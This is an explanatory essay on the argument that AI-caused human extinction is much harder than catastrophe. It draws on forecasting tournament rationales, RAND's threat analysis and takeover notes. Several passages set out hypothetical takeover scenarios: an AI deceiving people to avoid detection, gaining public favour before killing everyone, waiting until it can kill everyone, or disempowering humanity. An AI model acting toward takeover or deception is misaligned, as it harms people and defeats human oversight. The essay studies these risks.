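# The "extinction is hard" argument about AI catastrophe

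## What the argument says and how forecasters used it

The "extinction is hard" argument is that AI could kill a very large number of people but would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Its proponents reason that extinction would require many separate steps to succeed and that some people would survive almost any disaster.

The argument appears often in the written reasoning from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which superforecasters and experts on the relevant risks estimated the chances of various global disasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The tournament superforecasters' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was well under 1%, and the AI experts' median was about eight times higher.

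### Four different outcomes

Discussions of AI risk often run several outcomes together, and the argument applies to only one of them.

Extinction is the death of every human. One tournament team imagined an AI system that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding, which would cause extinction if everyone suffocated. The tournament's organizers also counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction, so a forecast of extinction could include scenarios in which a few thousand people survived.

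In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If a pathogen designed with the help of AI killed a billion people in two years and then died out, that would qualify.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction would be one, but so would a war that left a few million survivors whose descendants never got beyond subsistence farming.

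Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. For example, AI systems might run every government and army while people live comfortably but are unable to change any of the systems' decisions.

Someone can fully accept the "extinction is hard" argument and still expect disempowerment. The tournament had no question about disempowerment, so its forecasts are hard to compare with some better-known estimates. Ord, for example, gives a 10% probability of existential catastrophe from AI over roughly a century, but existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

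### The argument in premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. For AI to cause extinction, a series of steps must all succeed. Someone builds very capable AI, the AI has goals that are harmful to people, it gains access to the means of killing on a huge scale, and human defenses fail.
2. The last step, leaving no survivors, is hard even after most of humanity has died.
3. Each step may fail.
4. So extinction is far less likely than catastrophe.

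A hurdle is a step that must succeed before AI could cause extinction. If the hurdles are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a small number.

The claim about survivors carries most of the weight. An AI system that is too weak to do much harm, or that never gets near a weapon, causes neither extinction nor catastrophe. Doubts about those early hurdles therefore lower both probabilities together and open no gap between them. To conclude that extinction is *far* less likely than catastrophe, one needs a reason why killing the last people is harder than killing the first billion. (Human defense is a partial exception, since people might fail to prevent a billion deaths and still stop an attack before it reached everyone.)

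A person can also believe that leaving no survivors is hard without doubting the earlier steps, and so think AI takeover quite probable but extinction improbable. The tournament's team 339 supposed that superintelligent AI exists, that its goals conflict with human ones, and that it is already killing people. Tracking down enough of them to meet the tournament's definition of extinction would, the team wrote, still be "incredibly resource intensive".

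Rapid progress in AI, or proof that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, makes the early steps toward extinction seem more likely. But it is little evidence of whether anyone would be left alive on a remote island.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Its overview of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, lists forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

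Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the four-stage design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made any last changes.

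Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and the organizers paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing the main arguments its members had made for higher and lower forecasts. These rationales are the main record of how people responded to the "extinction is hard" argument when they had months to think about it.

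Accuracy was harder to reward, because a payment due in 2100 gives forecasters little incentive and nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly forecasting extinction. For questions that resolve after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the closest predictions scored best. The rationale is that the best way to guess a careful group's conclusions is often to reason carefully yourself.

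There is some evidence that asking people to predict superforecasters' answers makes them more accurate. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public, split evenly into three groups, answered questions that resolved soon. One group had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money for accuracy, and one had to predict superforecasters' answers. The latter two did about equally well, and both beat the group with no incentive. No one knows whether the result carries over to events 80 years away. The published medians also mostly come from participants' own beliefs, and participants earned nothing for getting those right.

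### What the teams wrote

On extinction, the most common objection was about logistics. Team 338 wrote that "it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone". Team 341 pointed to "the high bar needed to kill nearly all of the population". Team 337 noted that an AI system would have 78 years to kill about 8 billion people or more, who are ingenious, adaptable and live all over the earth.

Several teams added that an AI system would have little reason to hunt people in isolated places, because they would pose no threat to it. Team 343 compared these people to raccoons, which humans have never bothered to exterminate. This objection about motive is separate from the logistical one, though the rationales tend to mix them. Cheap and plentiful killing machines would make the logistics manageable, but an AI system would still need a reason to send them to the highlands of Papua New Guinea.

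Forecasters also raised the earlier hurdles. Some doubted that the methods of 2022 would ever produce very capable AI. Members of team 337 thought that AI systems would more likely control humans than destroy them, because humans are a useful resource. Team 343 observed that creating a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence. Team 336 stressed that major military powers would try to stop a hostile AI system while it was still acquiring factories and chips.

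Team 341 said almost the same thing about catastrophe as about extinction, that killing even 10% of the population would be a logistical feat and so very improbable. This position is reasonable, but it is a different argument, because if mass killing is hard from the start, the difficulty of reaching survivors hardly matters. When forecasters wrote that "the logistics" made extinction unlikely, some apparently meant that the last few thousand people would be hard to reach, while others meant that killing even the first 800 million would be hard.

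Members of team 338 with higher forecasts replied that very capable AI would develop technologies nobody has yet thought of, so today's obstacles are a poor guide. They also pointed out that extinction could be a side effect, as in the oxygen example. This second reply seems to me more serious, because an AI system that made the air unbreathable would not have to search for survivors.

### The forecasts

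The medians for AI, from the table in Hadshar's overview, were these:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought extinction less likely than catastrophe, as the argument predicts. The size of the gap is more surprising. For 2030, the superforecasters' median for catastrophe is 100 times their median for extinction. For 2050 it is about 24 times, and for 2100 less than six. The experts' ratio for 2100 is four. (Dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what any individual believed.)

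The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction, a ratio of more than 50. Their ratio for AI was much lower, which implies that they thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely to end in extinction, but much more likely to do so than a nuclear one. Humanity's wide dispersal can't explain the difference, because it applies in both cases. A plausible explanation is that a nuclear war ends, while a hostile AI system could go on killing afterwards.

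Doubts about whether capable AI will arrive explain only part of the low extinction figure. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arisen by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

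However, the two groups may have pictured different kinds of advanced AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 and the experts by 2046, which is not a huge difference. Yet the experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. Many superforecasters seem to have imagined an advanced AI that changes the world rather slowly.

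### How far to trust the numbers

The tournament documents what its participants believed in October 2022, but it cannot establish that they were right. Karger himself warned against assuming that the true risk lies somewhere between the two groups' estimates. Researchers know little about how well anyone forecasts very improbable events.

According to Karger, the experts were a convenience sample of people who heard about the project and were willing to spend months on it. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have affected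 the superforecasters, since three of them told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

Participants also complained about the effort required. One wrote in the same discussion that he had engaged less than he wanted because the work was so demanding. A single forecast about pandemics took him around 90 minutes, and he had forgotten his reasoning by the time teammates responded. Others found comment threads a poor place to settle deep disagreements. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent, but he said others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". His defense, which is probably true but only partly reassuring, is that no earlier study had got this much engagement out of experts and superforecasters on these topics.

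Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views. Between the first stage and the last, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' from 6% to 3%. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier to do when no result will prove them wrong. A follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular, and they barely converged either.

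A more worrying problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has recently seen. Some experts openly took their forecasts from Ord's book, and superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. How the organizers asked for numbers may have mattered even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100, which was between the medians of the two tournament groups. When the researchers showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million.

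The lower figure is not a reliable measure of what people believed, because when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people just chose the lowest number still on it. The survey does show that someone who means "very unlikely" may write 2% or one in 30 million depending on the form of the question. As of 2024 the institute had not repeated the test with superforecasters or experts. They are presumably more used to small probabilities, but the survey still makes the difference between 0.38% and 3% look less reliable.

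The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks of AI extinction by 2100, with a median of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts (five people). Some people hoped these scores would show whom to believe, but the groups were small. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time talking to one another.

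By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, which made a more direct test possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

The forecasts of AI progress were far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers AI results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across these four results, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone,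 the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

These misses count against the doubts about capable AI that appear in the rationales, and they count against the superforecasters more than the experts. They don't bear directly on how hard it would be to kill everyone, since none of the resolved questions tested this. Accuracy on the 38 questions also doesn't show which side to trust about existential risk, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about that risk were all close to zero.

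The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

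## Survivors, remote populations and refuges

The tournament teams gave examples of people who could survive a catastrophe. Team 344 wrote that two million people live in the Sahara, one of the most hostile environments on Earth, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of civilization. The team considered the tournament's threshold of 5,000 "an incredibly small number of people" by comparison. Team 342 argued that humanity would survive the worst possible biological weapon if even a single tribe isolated itself completely.

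Some of these examples are much better than others, because the tournament's definition of extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The uncontacted population of 10,000 is only twice that threshold, so a disaster that killed everyone else and a little over half of them would count as extinction. Team 342's lone tribe would almost certainly number fewer than 5,000, so that outcome would count as extinction even though the species would survive. The Sahara's population is much further above the threshold, although many people there presumably depend on food and fuel from outside.

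Isolation protects people from disease only while it lasts. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that epidemics of diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas.

Besides the argument that isolated people would pose no threat, team 339 considered a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI system that turns everything it can into paperclips. The team thought such a system might kill people for their resources but would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village.

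Both arguments seem right if the AI system compares the effort of a search with what it would gain today. But the danger that survivors pose to it might grow. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, agree that a hostile AI might find that hunting small remote groups takes too much effort, but they add that its calculation might change over time. A lack of motive also doesn't protect anyone if extinction is a side effect, as in the oxygen example. ÓhÉigeartaigh raises this possibility too.

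### How few people could recover

People who live through a disaster can still fail to keep the species going. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, write that to cause extinction, a catastrophe must either kill everybody or prevent a long-term recovery. The premise about survivors is therefore that some people outlive the event and that their descendants get through the decades that follow.

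The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the earth. Luisa Rodriguez put it at 100 to 1,000 in a study of civilizational collapse, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. Turchin and Green cite ecological studies that give minimums of about 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Humanity could therefore meet the tournament's definition of extinction while the survivors still had enough genetic diversity to recover.

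Even a population below the minimum might survive. Rodriguez points out that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly. However, those 350 people lived among much larger populations in a working economy, so the example is reassuring about inbreeding but provides little evidence that a small population could survive famine or storms.

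### Islands, bunkers and submarines

A refuge is a place, natural or built, where people could survive a global disaster and later rebuild a population. Most research on natural refuges is about islands, which can close their ports. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza, which Turchin and Green attribute to their quarantines.

Covid-19 provides similar evidence. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could best withstand global catastrophes, compares places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus, often islands, with places that did not. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal, while the others had 166.5 more.

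Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from a catastrophic pandemic in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines 14 indices. Boyd and Wilson also studied disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet and ruins harvests. The same three countries did well, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

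New Zealand would still suffer. A nuclear winter could cut its crop yields by 8% to 61%, according to models cited in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. Boyd and Wilson worried more about a halt in trade, because New Zealand's energy supply is precarious and it can't make some essential components. They thought that without preparation, its society could break down quickly.

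Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place on earth is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia comes closest, but it still depends on trade. Places also need different strengths to withstand different disasters. For example, a remote island can keep out a virus, but it is far from help if its power grid fails.

The review's standard is that a society can keep its critical functions going and look after its people, which is much more demanding than survival. A New Zealand without fuel or spare parts would not meet it but could still have far more than 5,000 people growing food. The review is therefore weaker evidence against the premise about survivors than it may seem.

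Purpose-built refuges are mostly still proposals. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, argue that refuges would protect people best if they could operate independently of the earth's surface, either underground or in space. Supplying food and handling waste are among the difficulties. Turchin and Green suggest converting nuclear submarines into refuges. The submarines would eventually need somewhere to dock, and an island with some supplies and a harbor would be enough.

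Turchin and Green also report that earlier researchers found most catastrophes either too small or too large for bunkers and other refuges to make a difference. They reply that even a one percent better chance of survival is worth having. That may justify building refuges, but it gives little reason to expect survivors, so the "extinction is hard" argument is stronger when it is based on the people who already live scattered around the world.

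### From collapse to extinction

Rodriguez examined what would happen to survivors of a catastrophe. She defined a collapse of civilization as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial food, water, power and government, for more than six months. For each of three catastrophes, she judged how likely a collapse was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

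| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction, in Rodriguez's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

Much of her optimism comes from the stored food and other supplies that the dead would leave behind. Survivors could live on these for a time, which would give them a chance to learn to farm, fish and hunt. The fewer the survivors, the longer the supplies would last, until they spoiled. With 800,000 people left, she expected the supplies to last well over a decade.

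City dwellers who survived a catastrophe might not know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the Inuit who lived there. But she estimates that there are between one and two billion subsistence farmers, and most of them already know how to grow their own food.

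Small bands would also need to find one another to form a genetically viable group. Rodriguez calculated that if the 800,000 survivors lived in groups of 100, each group would have to cross an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area to meet another. She thought some would manage this within a generation, even without radios. They would all fail to meet only if thousands of groups kept avoiding each other for decades, perhaps from fear of disease.

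Rodriguez's main argument is arithmetical. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that they all die out is *pⁿ*. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000. The chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000 if each group has a 90% chance of dying out, and about 45% if each has a 99% chance. She thought 90% was the most anyone should assume for groups of that size.

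The result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. This is roughly true for droughts and local epidemics, since a drought in Chile doesn't affect people in Tasmania. But a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and Rodriguez acknowledges that any such link between the groups' fates makes her calculation too optimistic.

She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not at somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This makes the tournament's threshold of 5,000 less arbitrary than it looks, because a population that small would probably die out. Her estimate may be too pessimistic for uncontacted tribes, who would not need to learn new skills to survive.

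Rodriguez called the study a first step. She spent about an hour on whether the 800,000 would survive natural disasters, and less than another hour on whether they could feed themselves. She also set aside the possibility of a second catastrophe, and of centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. The case for surviving the first few decades is fairly good, but her study offers little guidance about the period after that.

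### RAND's test of the premise

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The researchers adopted the premise about survivors as their hypothesis, supposing that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove this by working out how AI might exploit each of three threats. They counted only the end of the whole species as extinction, and assumed that a few thousand people could eventually revive it. They examined whether AI could cause extinction but not whether it would try.

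The hypothesis held for only one of the three:

- **Nuclear war.** The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Some people would survive even if it launched every warhead in existence.
- **Pathogens.** They could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves.
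- **Geoengineering**, meaning deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. They judged that this could make the earth uninhabitable. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls it "a true extinction threat", but adds that it is unclear what part AI would play.

The nuclear and climate verdicts differ because dispersal protects people better from nuclear weapons than from a change to the whole planet's climate. Nuclear weapons destroy particular places, and there are too many places to destroy them all. A global change in climate would reach even the Sahara and the remotest island.

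RAND also listed four things an AI system would need to cause extinction in any of these ways. It would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The team concluded that an AI system lacking any one of them would fail. But Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

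He concluded that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about but was not an absurd possibility. He also wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That finding covers only the three threats the team studied, so it doesn't rule out the side effects that some tournament forecasters worried about.

The RAND report is more pessimistic than Rodriguez about the decades after a catastrophe. The Sociable quotes the report's warning that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because the survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

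People on both sides can find support in this study. It began with skeptics, who ended up unable to rule extinction out. But it gives no probabilities, and "we cannot rule it out" is compatible with a forecast of 0.38% or much lower.

### An AI system in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. Its main objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI system might likewise take control after killing very few people, and it could then cause extinction by any means and over any period it chose. The Observatory also objected that RAND had no reason to assume that a very capable AI system would confine itself to three familiar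 threats.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter defended RAND. He argued that the report had deliberately covered only techniques that could cause extinction, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. He said nuclear weapons would be no better at killing everyone after an AI takeover than before it. In his view, even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and critics should describe a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory's side answered that whoever controls a population can do what they want with it, and that an AI system in control might have billions of years to do so.

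Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. RAND asked whether particular tools could kill everyone while people were still able to resist and hide, and the defense is fair for that question. The Observatory's point about time matters more for the probability that AI eventually causes extinction, since a task that is nearly impossible in a year may be manageable over several centuries. But the Dutch example shows only that taking control can require few resources. The Germans did not go on to kill all 9 million people, and an AI system in control would still need a reason to kill everyone, without which the outcome is disempowerment rather than extinction.

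The tournament's forecasts stopped at 2100, but the follow-up survey that assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070 also asked about extinction by 2200. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% for 2100 to 3% for 2200, while the experts' rose from 6% to 7%. Some superforecasters may have thought that an AI system would need until after 2100 to cause extinction.

### Disasters that do not adapt

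Most of the evidence for survivors comes from disasters that don't target them. A virus can't plan a way past a quarantine, and volcanic ash falls regardless of where people have taken refuge. Jehn and colleagues cover nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics, but not a hostile AI system.

Turchin and Green consider an army of military drones that receives a wrong command and attacks people indiscriminately. They suggest that islanders with no robots nearby might survive until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. This kind of disaster ends by itself, but islanders could not count on outlasting an AI system that could make more drones and plan a search.

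Such a system would also undermine Rodriguez's arithmetic. With 80 independent groups, each 90% likely to die out, the probability of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. If there is also a one in ten chance that something deliberately tracks down and kills every group, the probability is at least 10%, however many groups there are. The one in ten is only an illustration. The real figure depends on what the AI system can do and whether it has any reason to search, which can't be learned from research on epidemics and nuclear winters.

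## Replies from people who rate the risk higher

People who rate the risk higher tend to focus on what an AI system could do and how long it would have to do it, whereas research on survivors focuses on the people who might live through a disaster. They raised these questions with skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study to the tournament, which ran in April and May 2023.

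### The follow-up study

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

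Participants argued on a forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarize each other's views before looking for questions that might change their minds. When the researchers later asked for the skeptics' best arguments, both groups mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone, so the concerned group had heard the argument.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, in which the world population stays below 1 million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. If a few tribes survived but their descendants never recovered, that would still count. One skeptic had at first paid little attention to the collapse part of the definition, and raised their forecast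 from 0.1% to 0.3% partly because of it, before settling on 0.2%.

The skeptics' median for existential catastrophe began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

### What a superintelligence could do

The concerned participants doubted that people would stay as hard to reach as they are now. One of them, whom the researchers call Pascal, imagined an AI system that first wins public favor and helps develop the world until very few people live anywhere inaccessible, and that knows where those few are. Another, Ume, listed some possible methods of killing and added that a superintelligence would think of many that a human can't. On this view, our failure to imagine a workable method is weak evidence that none exists.

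Pascal also tried to restate the disagreement by asking whether skeptics would change their forecasts if an AI system could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, a skeptic, said yes. Claire, another skeptic, compared humans to ants, which we mostly leave alone, but thought people might exterminate ants if doing so took that small a share of their resources.

Pascal then estimated how powerful AI would have to be to cause extinction so cheaply. If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would grow more than 60-fold. Pascal still thought it unlikely that AI could do this, unless it also invented radically new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would grow more than 2,000-fold, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that AI could.

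The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the skeptics gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But eight of the 22 participants said growth on that scale would make them *less* worried. Some of them reasoned that it would show people had powerful AI under control.

Skeptics had other answers too. Gus pointed out that thinking of a way to kill everyone is much easier than carrying it out before people can respond. Kim argued that a very powerful AI system has little to fear from humans and so little need to exterminate them, whereas a weaker one has more need but is more likely to fail. Pascal thought that a system able to kill 60% of humanity would be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone.

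Kim's point is a good argument against the scenario where an AI system kills people because they threaten it, but it doesn't apply if people are simply in the way. Methods no one has imagined are a reason to distrust extremely low forecasts, but they can't by themselves justify a high one. The argument also concerns systems that don't exist yet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current AI can't cause humanity to lose control.

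### Death as a side effect

AISafety.info, a group of specialists and volunteers who explain AI risk to the public, replies directly to the tournament's forecasters in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* The group accepts the forecasters' points about remote populations but argues that those populations would still be affected by whatever else an AI system did.

Suppose a misaligned superintelligence has undisputed control of the world and expands its industry exponentially. Its growth would not reach its limits until it began to exhaust the solar system's matter and energy. Long before that, it might cover the land with factories and data centers, warm the planet with their waste heat, or capture the sunlight that crops need.

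As in the oxygen example, the system would not need to search for survivors. But the reply assumes that people will build a superintelligence and fail to align or control it, that its takeover won't fail partway, and that it won't care about people even slightly. AISafety.info states most of these assumptions, and the last is the weakest.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt agrees that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive, industrial expansion would probably kill everyone. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and sacrifice well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually obtain. Even a very small preference for human survival might therefore be enough for them to spare people.

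Greenblatt suggests that an AI system might want to spare people because its training left it with some concern for them, or because other beings, such as aliens it met later, might reward it for sparing them. He thinks it about 85% likely that the system would have at least a small motivation to do so. He also gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for example because several AI systems were racing one another to expand and none could risk the delay of sparing people.

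A commenter on his notes found the argument reasonable but saw at most a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would care even a little about people. The commenter argued that giving an AI system real concern for people would require much of alignment work to succeed, in which case there would probably be no takeover. This is a serious objection, although training might instill a weak concern for people without also instilling obedience.

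Some skeptics in the follow-up study expected more than weak concern, because they thought AI systems trained on human data would absorb human values. Others thought a superintelligence might be indifferent to people and busy with something harmless, such as pure mathematics. Flint suggested that an AI system seeking resources should leave Earth quickly, since nearly all resources are elsewhere. But it would presumably need to build its first spacecraft here, and it could also take other resources from Earth. People would survive an indifferent system only if its projects happened to leave them air, water and food.

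### No deadline

A skeptic with the alias Blake asked why an effectively immortal AI system that wanted people gone would hurry to kill them all within a human lifetime when it could sterilize them slowly. Blake used this to argue for a low forecast for 2100, but RAND's critics used much the same idea to argue for more concern.

A low probability of extinction by 2100 is consistent with a high eventual probability, because a slow extinction is less likely to be complete by then. Greenblatt, for instance, counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years of it.

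One of the study's moderators offered two reasons why an AI system might hurry. The universe is expanding, so a system that wants as many resources as possible loses some every year it waits. And people who have built one powerful AI system might build a rival to it. Blake replied that the moderator was imagining a superintelligence with oddly stupid ambitions.

Extinction might also follow a gradual loss of power. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future (2026) wrote that humanity could lose all its power and die out, either quickly through a rogue AI system or gradually. The contributor thought this outcome could be more likely than not.

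The skeptics mostly doubted that AI would take control any time soon. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, and three of the 11 said it would never happen. The concerned group's median was 2045. Yet both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The skeptics thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones and that some important tasks would still need people.

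Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts came much closer together. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The medians were:

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
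| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The same survey gives separate medians for each outcome before 2100, and the skeptics' medians for the different kinds of extinction add up to about 0.06%. Nearly all of their 7.6% comes from outcomes with survivors, so the figures don't suggest that they expected extinction and only placed it later. The researchers did not publish a similar breakdown for later centuries, though Blake personally forecast a 4% chance of extinction by 2200, far above Blake's figure for 2100.

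### Survivors without power

Some worried researchers will grant that extinction is unlikely but do not find this very reassuring. Greenblatt writes that an AI takeover that some people survived would still leave humans disempowered and would probably make the long-run future much worse. He thinks it should make little practical difference to most people whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction.

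One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the follow-up study broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader also thought the focus on extinction might be misleading.

One reply to the "extinction is hard" argument accepts that extinction is unlikely but disputes how much that matters, because AI could still cause catastrophes that leave survivors. A skeptic can fairly answer that someone who says AI will probably kill everyone should defend that claim, not switch to a different one when challenged. But a skeptic who concludes that AI risk is small because extinction is unlikely overlooks those other catastrophes.

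Not everyone agrees that losing power to AI would be bad. One skeptic in the study expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power and would in most cases be upset if it didn't, because the AI would probably have learned human values. People who call disempowerment a catastrophe usually have in mind disempowerment under an indifferent system, which is different from permanent disempowerment under a benevolent one.

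The skeptics accepted that extinction is hard, but they rated some other bad outcomes as more likely than the concerned group did. They gave a median probability of 4% that before 2100 people will use AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, for example through a surveillance state, compared with the concerned group's 2%. For misery that AI causes without anyone directing it to, the skeptics' median was 2.5% and the concerned group's was 1%. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

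### How many people would die after a takeover

Greenblatt's best guess is that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Averaging over the ways a takeover might go, he expects about half of the people then alive to die. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but they show which dangers he thinks matter most.

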